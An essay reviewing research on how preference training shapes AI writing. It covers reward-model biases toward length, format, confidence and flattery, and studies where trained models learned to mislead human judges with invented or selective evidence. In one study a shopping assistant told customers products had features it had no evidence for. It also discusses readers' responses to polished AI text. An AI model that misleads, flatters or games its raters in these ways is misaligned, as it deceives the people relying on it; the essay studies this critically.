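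Companies presumably build detectors mostly from chatbot output, so a low score doesn't prove that base models write like people. But the further-trained models' text also had less word-for-word overlap with a large collection of writing from before 2023. Later training seems to move models away from the mix of styles in human writing and towards a style of their own. This training usually includes both imitation of good answers and preference training, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Lambert's pairs of answers, from models that differed only in preference training, suggest that preference training accounts for much of the structure, formatting and length.

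### How preference training rewards form

The reward model in preference training gives every answer a score, *r*, that predicts which of two answers raters will choose. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

> probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, and 88% when A leads by two.

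Suppose raters see two answers to the question of how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth:

> like 8 min and a bit, its 150 million km and light does 300 thousand km a sec

> Sunlight takes about four minutes to reach the Earth. The Sun is roughly 150 million kilometres away, and light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second.

The first answer is right, since 150 million divided by 300,000 is 500 seconds. The second gives the same correct figures but the wrong result. Suppose seven in ten raters skip the division and choose the second answer because it reads better. To predict that 70% preference, the reward model must score the second answer 0.85 points higher than the first, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.85) is 0.70.

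When developers train the language model to get high scores, they add a penalty for differing too much from the original model. In the standard version, ideal training multiplies the original model's odds of writing one answer rather than another by e^(d/β), where *d* is the difference in scores and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, the odds of the tidy wrong answer become 5.4 times as high. A model that used to write the two answers equally often would now write the wrong one 84% of the time.

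Raters who skip the division would like a tidy answer that gave the correct figure, eight minutes, just as much as the tidy wrong one, and raters who know the answer would prefer it. On questions that no rater can check, though, preference training makes the model's answers tidier but leaves them about as accurate as they were after pre-training.

### What raters and reward models favour

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they want from AI with how they score its answers. In its data, 1,396 people rated the importance of several qualities and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. On a 100-point scale, they rated the importance of being factual and informative at 88.7 on average, and fluency at 86.8. But length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, predicted the answers' scores at least as well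 as automatic measures of the qualities people had rated.

That doesn't make the raters insincere, since people who cared most about a quality gave higher scores to models that other participants considered strong on it. A program that counts features of a text may be poor at measuring whether an answer is informative. Chen and colleagues also did not check the answers for accuracy, so their results show that form matters to raters, but not that it matters more to them than truth. Hosking and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence. They found, according to Chen and colleagues' summary, that raters judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

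The bias toward longer answers is the best known, but its size varies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the answers people chose were only slightly longer than those they rejected, and slightly more often joyful or loving in tone. Longer answers may also deserve to win because they contain more information, so *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats part of the link between length and reward as legitimate. It also cites evidence that the link flattens beyond about 100 tokens. The bias matters more where a wrong answer can do harm. In clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers were longer, but that answers with higher preference scores tended to do worse on the qualities most important for safety.

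The reward model can exaggerate whatever raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined the human choices used to train reward models. When only one of two answers had a structured format, such as a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then tested reward models trained on such data with answers rewritten to change one feature while keeping the rest as constant as they could. The models picked the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. People liked structure too, but on jargon and vagueness the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across five features, including length and flattery, the average correlation with preference was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

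A small preference in the data thus became a strong one in the reward model, sometimes one that people didn't share. The same happens with confidence. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, reward models score confident-sounding answers more highly, which encourages language models to drop hedges whether or not certainty is justified. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even leading reward models favor overconfidence, flattery, and phrasing typical of particular model families. Developers who use such a reward model may end up training new models to copy the phrasing of existing ones.

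### The style that results

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) looked for signs that AI texts use stronger rhetoric than their evidence supports. The study compared 225 argumentative texts, a third by experts, a third by other people and a third by four leading models. The AI texts averaged 7.13 tricolons (runs of three parallel phrases) each, against 3.73 for experts and 4.87 for other people. The AI texts were somewhat longer, but they still had about 1.7 times as many tricolons per sentence as the experts' texts. They also had twice the human rate of "performed hesitancy", phrases that sound uncertain without tying the doubt to any evidence. 24% of the AI texts left the question open at the end, compared with 2.7% of the experts' texts.

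Some of this may come from the instructions. Bakhshi told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, and a model can do this with a few cautious phrases. A language model also annotated the texts, without a full check against human annotators. The four models didn't differ detectably, but one of them supplied only 12 texts, so only a large difference would have shown up. The counts of tricolons are probably more reliable than the judgements about which doubts are genuine.

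A shared style becomes more noticeable when millions of people use the same few models. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, since published in Nature Human Behaviour, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tracked large collections of Reddit stories, local news and computer-science abstracts from 2018 onwards. After ChatGPT's release, the writing in all three became more uniform in complexity, though in the abstracts this trend had begun earlier and then steepened. A rise in AI-written text predicted later falls in variety among the stories and abstracts, but not in the news, where editors may already have kept the style uniform.

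Such trends could have other causes, so Sourati and colleagues also ran an experiment. They had three models polish 2,000 stories and abstracts written before ChatGPT. Rewriting made the texts more alike, cutting the variance in their complexity by 21% to 50% across datasets and models. The rewrites stayed close in meaning to the originals on a measure of semantic similarity, although such a measure would barely change if one fact were altered.

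Preference training probably adds to this. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, concludes that reinforcement learning has made models more coherent and better at following instructions, but somewhat less varied in style. If raters everywhere tend to prefer the same kind of answer, a model that writes in one well-liked style will score better than one that varies.

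### Learning to convince the rater

A model might also learn to persuade raters with bad arguments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the story. In another task, students had ten minutes to judge whether a computer program worked.

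Training the model raised the share of its outputs that people accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely changed their accuracy. People also became worse at spotting errors. In one version of the story task, they accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained model sometimes invented evidence or picked only the passages that supported its answer.

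Many researchers took this as evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the language model didn't have enough text to work out the answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument only on how good it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and gave both models the full story, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

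Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic, since human raters often can't check a long document. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and had no human judges, so they have not ruled out the original effect elsewhere. But their result changes what the experiment is evidence for. A model does best by being right when it can find the answer and the judge can check it, but when neither is possible, it can improve its score only by sounding more convincing.

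### Measuring indifference to truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, speech produced without regard for whether it is true, to language models. Its Bullshit Index compares the probability a model assigns to a statement being true when answering a multiple-choice question, which the paper calls the model's internal belief, with whether the model asserts that statement when talking to a user.

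> Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between belief and assertion. It equals the average belief in statements the model asserts minus the average belief in those it denies, divided by the standard deviation of all the beliefs and multiplied by √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of statements it asserts. Suppose a shopping assistant holds four possible features of a phone to be true with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1:

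| What the assistant tells the customer | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The phone has the two likely features and lacks the two unlikely ones | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| It has the first three features and lacks the fourth | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| It has the first and fourth and lacks the other two | 0 | 1 |
| It lacks the two likely features and has the two unlikely ones | −0.99 | 0.01 |

The last assistant is a liar. It scores as low as the honest one because its claims depend just as closely on its beliefs, but it says the opposite of what it believes. Someone who knew this could learn the truth by assuming the opposite of what it says, whereas the third assistant's claims don't show what it believes.

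Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after preference training for immediate user satisfaction. Training raised the index by 0.285. The change in what one model told customers was more dramatic:

| What the model knew about the requested feature | Said the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
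| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the model was 7.4 times as likely to say that a product had the feature when that was true as when it was false. After training, the ratio was 1.4, so a customer who heard "yes" learned very little. The model had mostly stopped reporting its internal beliefs, whose accuracy had not fallen to the same extent. Ratings of its answers went up.

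Of the four kinds of bullshit that Liang and colleagues counted, paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true) was the most harmful to customers' choices after training, followed by unverified claims. Empty rhetoric became more common but had no significant effect on how well people chose. This counts against the boldest claim about polish, because false or selective information, rather than fine phrasing, misled these customers.

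These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the training rewarded them for pleasing customers who did not yet know what they were buying. The experiment shows that such a reward can lead a model to make claims it has no evidence for. It can't show how much this happens in current products, whose developers also use other rewards.

### The Epistemia argument

Some researchers think the problem lies deeper than the reward. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that a language model has no means of judging truth, and that this changes what it means to get an answer from one. The argument has three premises.

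1. *Models track linguistic plausibility, not truth.* A model writes by taking one probable step after another through a network of words. True and false continuations come from the same probabilities, and nothing in the procedure marks which is which.
2. *Readers receive an answer without doing the evaluation.* A search engine lists documents and leaves people to compare them. A chatbot merges the sources into one finished reply.
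3. *Readers take fluency and confidence as signs of credibility.* These are useful signs in ordinary conversation, so people go on using them.

They conclude that plausibility comes to substitute for judgement. They call this condition Epistemia, in which a person feels they know something without the work of forming a justified belief.

Most of the essay defends the first premise. It divides human judgement into seven stages and describes a "fault line" between people and models at each. In this account, people start from perception and a social situation, while models start from text that software has split into tokens. People draw on remembered events, care about outcomes and reason about causes, while models rely on statistical associations. People can also notice that they are unsure and decline to judge, and they have something at stake if they are wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues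 don't expect larger models to close these gaps. They think connecting a model to documents or search tools makes it "more convincing rather than more knowing."

The experiments on ease of reading support the third premise, though the effects were modest and shrank when people had better information. The second premise describes something readers often do but don't have to, since they can open the sources a chatbot cites or ask it for the case against its answer. Finished answers aren't new either, since few people check an encyclopaedia. The difference must be that an encyclopaedia's editors did some checking for the reader, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that nothing comparable happens inside a model.

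Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that Epistemia persists when a model's answers are accurate, because the harm is that readers skip evaluating them. This makes the claim hard to test using a model's error rate. A test would need evidence about readers, such as whether chatbot users check answers less than search engine users do, and whether they can defend what they come to believe. The essay offers a theory of why readers might skip evaluation, but no new measurements.

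### Bullshit without a liar

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, raises a similar worry using Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter cares only about the impression he makes. DeVilling's example is a chatbot with no access to shipping records that says a package should arrive in three to five business days. Even if the reply turns out to be correct, it is bullshit because nothing about the package influenced it.

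DeVilling attributes this mainly to preference training, in which raters reward complete, courteous answers and mark down "I don't know". This explanation is more hopeful than Epistemia, since developers can change what they reward. But it overstates the case, because raters also value accuracy. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment, a reward model built from human preferences made a model more accurate. How much accuracy affects the reward depends on how easily the judge can check it.

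The two accounts are also harder to combine than they look. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that a model has beliefs of any kind. The Bullshit Index compares a model's claims with something like a belief, for which Liang and colleagues use the probability the model gives to a statement. If models had nothing like beliefs, it would make no sense to say that training had taught them to disregard what they believe.

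### Evidence that models track more than wording

Experiments on the inside of models give some reason to doubt the first premise. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. The researchers could still read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they changed that internal position, the model chose moves that fit the change. Learning to predict the next symbol had led the model to represent the game that produced the symbols. Othello is a simple game with strict rules, so this doesn't prove that a model represents immigration policy in a similar way. But it does refute the general claim that a system trained to continue text can represent only text.

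Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that models lack understanding but denies that this makes their answers worthless. Hila distinguishes reflective justification, which someone has if she grasps why a claim is true, from reliabilist justification, which she has if she got the claim from a source that is usually right, such as a thermometer. Hila argues that models can give people the second kind by reliably passing on information that others have already justified.

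This answers the suggestion that a model's statements are true only by luck, provided the model is reliable on the subject. Hila still shares part of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' concern. If people accept reliable answers in place of understanding, fewer of them will be able to produce or check the knowledge the models pass on.

A mathematical result from 2026 is a problem for both views. Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that in November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean. The exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, grows as they get larger, and many researchers had expected it to be 2. A system that only repeated what experts usually write would also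 have favoured 2. The model cannot have been passing on someone else's justification for 9/4 either, because nobody had one.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues accept that outside checks can keep a model's output tied to the facts, and mathematics has unusually strict checks. Software can check each step of a proof, and developers can reward a model for correct proofs. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that models can find new truths where errors are detectable, but weaker evidence about their essays on tax policy. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If they are right, models may improve fastest in subjects where readers have the least need to judge by style.

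Some of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. If understanding requires perception and a personal stake in being right, no theorem could show that a language model has it. If it requires only internal representations that support correct new conclusions, the evidence that models understand is strong in mathematics and less consistent elsewhere.

### What the effect on readers requires

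Whether or not a model understands what it writes, its polish can mislead readers if it stays the same while the model's accuracy varies. DeVilling describes a model that answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but it words every reply as a flat "The answer is X", so the wording can't help a reader find the 15 errors. In terms of Bayes' rule, the wording has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader should be 70% confident in every answer.

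Now suppose the model hedged 12 of its wrong answers and 5 of its right ones. Of the 33 answers it stated without hedging, 30 would be right, or 91%. Of the 17 it hedged, only 5 would be right, or 29%. The model would be no more accurate than before, but a reader could tell which answers to check.

Real models fall between these cases. The trained shopping assistant said "yes" so freely that the answer gave customers little information. Doubt expressed only for effect is no better a guide than flat certainty. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that models trained to reason at length include markers of uncertainty, which are useful to the extent that they appear in the right places.

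A model that was wrong three times in ten but never sounded wrong would mislead readers in the same way whether or not it understood what it wrote. It would do less harm if its mistakes came out garbled, as those of early language models often did, even if it understood nothing.

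## Experiments that compare polish with content

To measure how strongly readers respond to polish, an experimenter has to change a text's prose without changing its claims. This is difficult, and several recent experiments on AI text changed both.

### What a clean test needs

Researchers can keep the claims fixed and vary the prose, which measures what polish adds. Or they can keep the prose fixed and vary the truth, which measures whether readers notice. A full test does both, with four versions of each text. Suppose researchers write four leaflets in favour of night buses and measure how far readers agree with the proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100. With invented figures, two of the claims about polish would predict these averages:

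| | Clumsy, well supported | Polished, well supported | Clumsy, empty | Polished, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If polish persuades regardless of substance | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| If polish adds to persuasion | 60 | 63 | 50 | 53 |

Polish raises agreement in both rows. Researchers who tested only the well-supported leaflets would see a gain but couldn't tell whether readers cared about the support. Comparing these leaflets with the empty ones shows that support makes no difference in the top row and adds 10 points in the bottom row.

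To test whether polish hides errors, researchers could plant the same ten errors in a clumsy text and a polished one, then ask readers to mark whatever is wrong. If readers mark six of the errors in the clumsy text and four in the polished one, polish seems to have hidden two. But some readers may distrust everything in a clumsy text, so researchers also have to count the true sentences that readers mark as wrong. If readers mark more of these in the clumsy text, they are more suspicious of it without being better at spotting errors.

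Researchers need to take care to keep the claims the same in both versions of a text, because small edits can change them. Changing "may help" to "helps", for example, makes a sentence smoother but also strengthens its claim. The versions should also be about the same length. Researchers need to use several pairs of texts, in case one pair differs in some unintended way, and assign readers to versions at random.

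The experiment with economics papers comes close to this standard, but it included no papers with planted errors. The comparison in *Beyond "Made with AI"* varied whether the content was true but included no clumsily written versions.

### A hundred rewrites by AI

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave a text to Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. As in the children's game of telephone, the result went to another copy of the model, which had the same instruction and no memory of earlier steps. After 100 steps, they asked for a version for a human reader. They ran each chain 100 times.

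One of the texts was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details in it, including names, sums, dates, quotations and hedges. On average, 8.8 survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text settled at around 50 words. The city's name always survived. Half of the hedges disappeared after a single step, and quotations lasted little longer.

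Losing a hedge or a name can change what a story claims. In the original, a councilman who had voted against the library plan said its budget was likely to grow, and mentioned a parks project that had run 40% over budget. The version that readers later saw leaves him out and lists "potential budget overruns of up to 40%" as a risk of the library project, which turns an opponent's comparison into a forecast. It also says that the project starts in January 2024, although the original gave no year. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the process as deletion rather than replacement, which fits the falling word count, but here the model also added and altered facts.

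Another set of chains began with ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from a very cautious one that described the link as speculative to a very bold one that described it as a "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The model made cautious texts bolder and bold texts more cautious, which removed 98.5% of the variance between them. An even tone is part of polish, but here it also removed substance, because a reader of the final text could no longer tell whether the original had presented the link as certain or as a guess.

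Disagreement also decreased. A text on data privacy began with three points of view, and an average of 0.91 remained. The model often replaced "one perspective" and "a second perspective" with a numbered framework. In texts with four competing arguments about housing or a campus speaker, the arguments that the researchers expected people to find stronger kept 25% of their key terms, while those expected to seem weaker kept 14%. Arguments for and against the proposals were kept about equally, so the model showed little political preference.

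### What happened to emotion

For the emotion experiments, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post by someone leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle, ranging from a flat announcement to one in capitals about shaking and crying happy tears. A second language model rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 7. The most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65. The next most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, which left it flatter than a post that had started with only mild feeling.

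Five more posts each expressed one emotion. After 100 steps, the rating model still detected anxiety in 96% of the anxious posts, anger in 94% of the angry ones and joy in 89% of the joyful ones. It detected hope in only 32% of the hopeful posts, classifying most of them as joyful, and disgust in just 4% of the disgusted ones. Anxiety changed most when the model wrote for a human, which in one step cut the share of anxious posts still classified as anxious from 96% to 27%. Most of the rest were classified as hopeful. The share for anger fell from 94% to 59%, while the share for joy held steady.

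This suggests that cheerfulness is part of how the model writes for people, a habit that preference training may encourage. However, the classification probably exaggerates the change, because the rating model had to choose one of the five emotions, with no "none" option. Hope was the obvious choice for even a bland note about starting a new job in a new city.

### How readers judged the rewritten texts

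Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each of the five kinds of content. Some read the original and others read a version that had gone through all 100 steps and the final one. These are some of their average ratings on seven-point scales:

| Text and question | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious sweetener text: I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 |
| Cautious sweetener text: I would consider using sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 |
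| Bold sweetener text: I trust the information | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Bold sweetener text: I would consider using sweeteners | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Data privacy: presents multiple perspectives fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Campus speaker: presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Campus speaker: support for hosting the speaker | 4.84 | 4.71 |
| Most intense post: feels like a genuine expression of feeling | 6.02 | 4.74 |

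Readers trusted the rewritten texts more, but the rewriting did not detectably change what they wanted done. They rated both rewritten sweetener texts more credible, trustworthy and convincing, by between half a point and a little over one point. They were no more willing to use sweeteners, and the drop in willingness after the cautious text could be due to chance. But they were more willing to share both texts, by 1.01 points for the cautious one and 0.54 for the bold one. Support for hosting the campus speaker and for the library project barely changed.

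The texts' wording and claims may explain much of the result more simply than the idea that polish makes people trust text that tells them less. The bold original called it irrefutable that sweeteners dictate weight loss, while its one-sentence replacement said that people use sweeteners to help them cut calories and manage their weight. Readers who trusted the replacement more were right to, because it claims far less. The cautious original hedged so heavily that it called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and it mentioned only scattered observations and the possibility that people's preferences might shift. Its replacement cited "recent research" and said that people who use sweeteners typically make up the calories later in the day, so it gained trust while claiming more than the original.

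Recall fell because the rewritten library story left out two of the facts that readers were tested on. People who read the original answered an average of 3.24 of the four factual questions correctly, compared with 1.69 for those who read the rewritten version. The rewritten version omitted the number of new jobs and the name of the councilman who objected to the timeline, and almost nobody who read it got those two questions right. On the two facts it kept, its readers scored 78% and 88%, about as well as the average for the original. They also noticed that information was missing, and gave the story lower ratings for having enough information to form an opinion.

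Some of the other comparisons are even less equal. The rewritten campus text listed four considerations, such as free expression and physical safety, without arguing for any of them, so readers had good reason to find it less fair than the 273-word original. The rewritten posts were third-person reports about "the user", so readers who found them less genuine were comparing a description of someone's feelings with a message from that person. One rewritten post also added a search for housing near a light-rail line, which the original never mentioned.

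These experiments were not a clean test, because they changed the prose, the claims, the length and sometimes the speaker all at once. According to the abstract, readers found the rewritten texts more polished, but no survey question asked about polish. Every chain used the same model and the same instruction, and asking a model to pass on "the important parts" is practically asking it to summarise. Few texts go through 100 AI rewrites before anyone reads them, so the losses in the first few rewrites are more relevant to everyday use. A news story that two or three AI tools have summarised could already have lost most of its hedges. The surveys tested only the texts at the end of the chain, so it is unknown whether readers would trust such a story more.

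### Translations that read well

Translation shows the conflict between readability and content more clearly, because the source determines what the output should say. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, asked 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, to try a system called TransLingo. The researchers had prepared the results in advance, but the system appeared to translate an English text into Chinese and back, and displayed the source beside the result. ChatGPT had paraphrased each source to make it easy to read. For a more faithful version, a researcher had restored content that the paraphrase had simplified or dropped.

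Half the sources were simple stories with words like "village" and "flower". The others came from a nineteenth-century translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, and their sentences averaged 72 words. For the stories, 38% of the content words in either the source or the easy paraphrase appeared in both, compared with only 14% for the *Meditations*. For the faithful versions, the figures were 71% and 45%.

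For the stories, readers rated the faithful version higher, at 5.85 out of 7 against 5.27 (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.25 to 0.92). They also had more trust in the system that had supposedly produced it. Readers who could follow the source evidently preferred a version that kept more of it, even though the other was easier to read. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers prefer easier text regardless of its content. For the *Meditations*, a more difficult source, the same kind of loss made no detectable difference to the ratings, which were 5.23 and 5.21 (interval for the difference, −0.38 to 0.41).

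Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, meaning that people can have the evidence in front of them and still be unable to use it. That is plausible, but the readers of Marcus Aurelius may have noticed the missing content and decided that plain English made up for it. A single rating of overall quality can't distinguish between these explanations. Separate questions about accuracy and readability would have helped.

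The design has other weaknesses. Mao and colleagues randomly assigned people to simple or difficult sources, but they tested the easy and faithful versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025, when attitudes to AI were changing quickly. But a general change in attitudes should have moved ratings for both kinds of source, and only ratings for the stories rose. The study also used just two texts of each kind, so something other than difficulty, such as genre or old-fashioned style, could explain the difference.

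People who need a translation are worse off than these participants. They usually can't read the source, so they have to judge the translation mostly by how well it is written.

### Errors in plausible answers

People who ask a chatbot a question often also have nothing to compare the answer with. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examined what evaluators overlook in such answers. Four chatbots answered 23 questions over three rounds, and three evaluators judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. The last round included trap questions about things that didn't exist. Gemini described the outcomes of a fictitious summit on AI and democracy in Brussels and cited credible references that were about other subjects. When asked about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education, it correctly replied that there was no such charter but then listed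 changes anyway, and none of the evaluators objected.

The evaluators tended to give credit for length and the number of references, whether or not the references supported the answer. One marked down a clear and complete answer for being too brief. They also had trouble keeping the criteria apart, and when asked about correctness they might comment on depth instead. All of them were researchers in communication technology who knew what the study was about, which suggests that expertise in a neighbouring field does little to prevent these mistakes.

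Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators became less able to recognise errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. Their study is too small to establish this, and they didn't score the answers for fluency or calculate what share of the errors people caught. The questions and rating forms changed between rounds, and the evaluators, who belonged to the research team, reported being overloaded, which can make people miss errors in any prose. The examples still suggest that a proper test should vary length and references at least as much as style. An evaluator who is impressed by a long answer with many sources may be responding to how much it seems to contain.

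### The same research in three versions

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using abstracts, the short summaries at the start of scientific papers. For each of a set of machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT, the researchers prepared three versions: the original abstract, the original edited by an AI model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old by current standards. The 69 participants had some knowledge of the field. About half were told how each abstract was produced, and the rest had to guess.

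Readers guessed no better than chance. They were right 35 times out of 98 (36%), compared with the 33% expected from picking randomly among three options. They recognised just 3 of the 33 abstracts that AI had written from scratch.

When readers chose their favourite of the three abstracts, they picked the AI-edited one 45% of the time and the others 27% to 28% each. This preference came from readers who knew each abstract's authorship, who picked the edited version 55% of the time. Readers who had to guess showed no significant preference. Better prose should have appealed to both groups, so the idea of a human expert with an AI editor may have appealed to readers more than the editing did. However, only 33 people were in the guessing group, so the study could easily have missed a modest preference for the edited prose.

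Trust followed a similar pattern, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Abstract | Average trust, author unknown | Average trust, author known |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The evidence that disclosure raised trust is weaker for abstracts written entirely by AI than for the other two kinds. Akpinar and colleagues infer an increase there too, but average trust was almost the same with and without disclosure, and the only difference is that the average with disclosure was significantly above zero. Guessing may also have lowered trust by itself. People in that group looked for signs of AI, which few people do when reading abstracts for their own purposes, and some took awkward grammar or the phrase "This paper proposes" as evidence of it.

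The edited abstracts come closer to a clean test than the rewriting chains because the model worked from the authors' own text and edited it only once. But it also had to follow guidelines on length and on stating the objectives and results, and nobody checked that every claim survived. Missing evidence, such as performance gains reported without numbers, was the most frequent theme in readers' comments on the edited abstracts, ahead of praise for clarity. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attentive readers who know the subject will notice such problems of substance. Close reading may even have made readers less likely to choose a text. They chose the abstract they had examined first, and rated in detail, only 22% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

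### When AI and human writers come out level

Some experiments find no difference between AI and human prose. In a master's thesis at the Kyiv School of Economics, *Perceived Persuasiveness of AI-Generated vs. Human-Written Texts Among Ukrainian Young Adults*, Tuzko (2026) collected 492 ratings from 123 people aged 18 to 35. Each person read four short arguments on wartime environmental questions, such as whether Ukraine should demand environmental reparations even if this prolonged peace talks. Members of a debating federation wrote one version of each argument, and GPT-5.3 Instant wrote the other. Participants were not told which texts were written by AI.

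Whether AI actually wrote a text made no difference to how persuasive or credible people found it, but they gave lower ratings to texts they believed were AI-written, even when they were wrong. Leaving out those who were unsure, they guessed correctly 52% of the time. Tuzko asked for the guesses after people had read and rated everything, so the belief that AI wrote a text may have lowered its ratings, or finding an argument weak may have led people to guess that AI wrote it.

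Readers' answers to a filler question before each text, such as their season of birth or favourite colour, determined which version they saw. This is probably close enough to random, though true randomization would have been safer. A greater limitation is that the study used only four texts by each kind of author.

This null result counts against the idea that AI prose has an unusual influence on readers, at least compared with the work of practised debaters. It is weaker evidence about polish, because debaters write well and Tuzko corrected the most obvious errors in their texts. Readers were therefore comparing one competent text with another, and arguments by people who write badly might have done worse. The most reliable sign of AI authorship was also in the content, since the model's texts could seem detached from the realities of the war.

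Persuasiveness ratings varied much more with a text's subject than with its author. On a five-point scale, the arguments for reparations and for cleaning up soil and water after shelling averaged 3.1 and 3.2. The arguments for taxing generators and for leaving parts of the front unfortified averaged 2.5 and 2.3, but most readers had disagreed with those two proposals before reading the arguments. The ratings measure how persuasive a text seemed, which may differ from how much it changed readers' opinions, and Tuzko did not measure their agreement again afterwards.

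## Conventional emotion and the impression a writer makes

When an AI model rewrote personal posts for human readers, anxiety and anger tended to fade while joy survived. Text like this is conventional in its emotion: it states plainly the feeling that most readers expect. Compare two sentences about a bereavement:

> Losing my mother broke my heart, and I will always treasure our time together.

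> I still ring her number to hear that it is out of service.

Readers recognise grief at once when a writer names it in stock phrases. They have nothing to work out and are unlikely to take offence. Many readers will find a text sadder if it conveys grief without mentioning it, but some will find it puzzling or a little morbid.

Preference training probably favours the first kind of sentence. Raters usually just pick the better of two answers, so a strong preference for the second kind counts no more than a mild preference for the first. The psychologist Cameron Jones, quoted in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), describes the personality that models learn as "average, inoffensive and accommodating".

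Expressing an emotion, arousing it in a reader and persuading the reader with it are different things. A man who writes to his council about a closed swimming pool expresses sadness if he says the closure devastated him. He arouses sadness if the councillor who reads the letter feels it too, and he persuades her if she becomes more willing to reopen the pool. A dry list of the children who have stopped swimming might sadden her more than anything he says about himself, and she might still decide that the council can't afford the pool. Persuasion researchers have tested storytelling and moral appeals as strategies, but studies of emotion in AI writing have often examined only what a text expresses or how good it is.

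### ChatGPT and the poets

The best-known comparison of AI and human poetry, Porter and Machery (2024), used ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky. They then asked ChatGPT for short poems in each poet's style and kept the first five, regardless of quality. Each of the 1,634 participants, few of whom read much poetry, saw one poet's five poems mixed with the five imitations and guessed which were which. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, and judged the imitations to be human work more often than the real poems.

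Another 696 people rated ten of the poems, five by poets and five by AI, on 14 qualities. On a seven-point scale, the AI poems scored 1.05 points higher for overall quality. They also scored higher on every other quality except originality, where there was no detectable difference. Porter and Machery told some of these people that poets had written all the poems, told others that AI had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote them. The AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.81 points compared with the human label.

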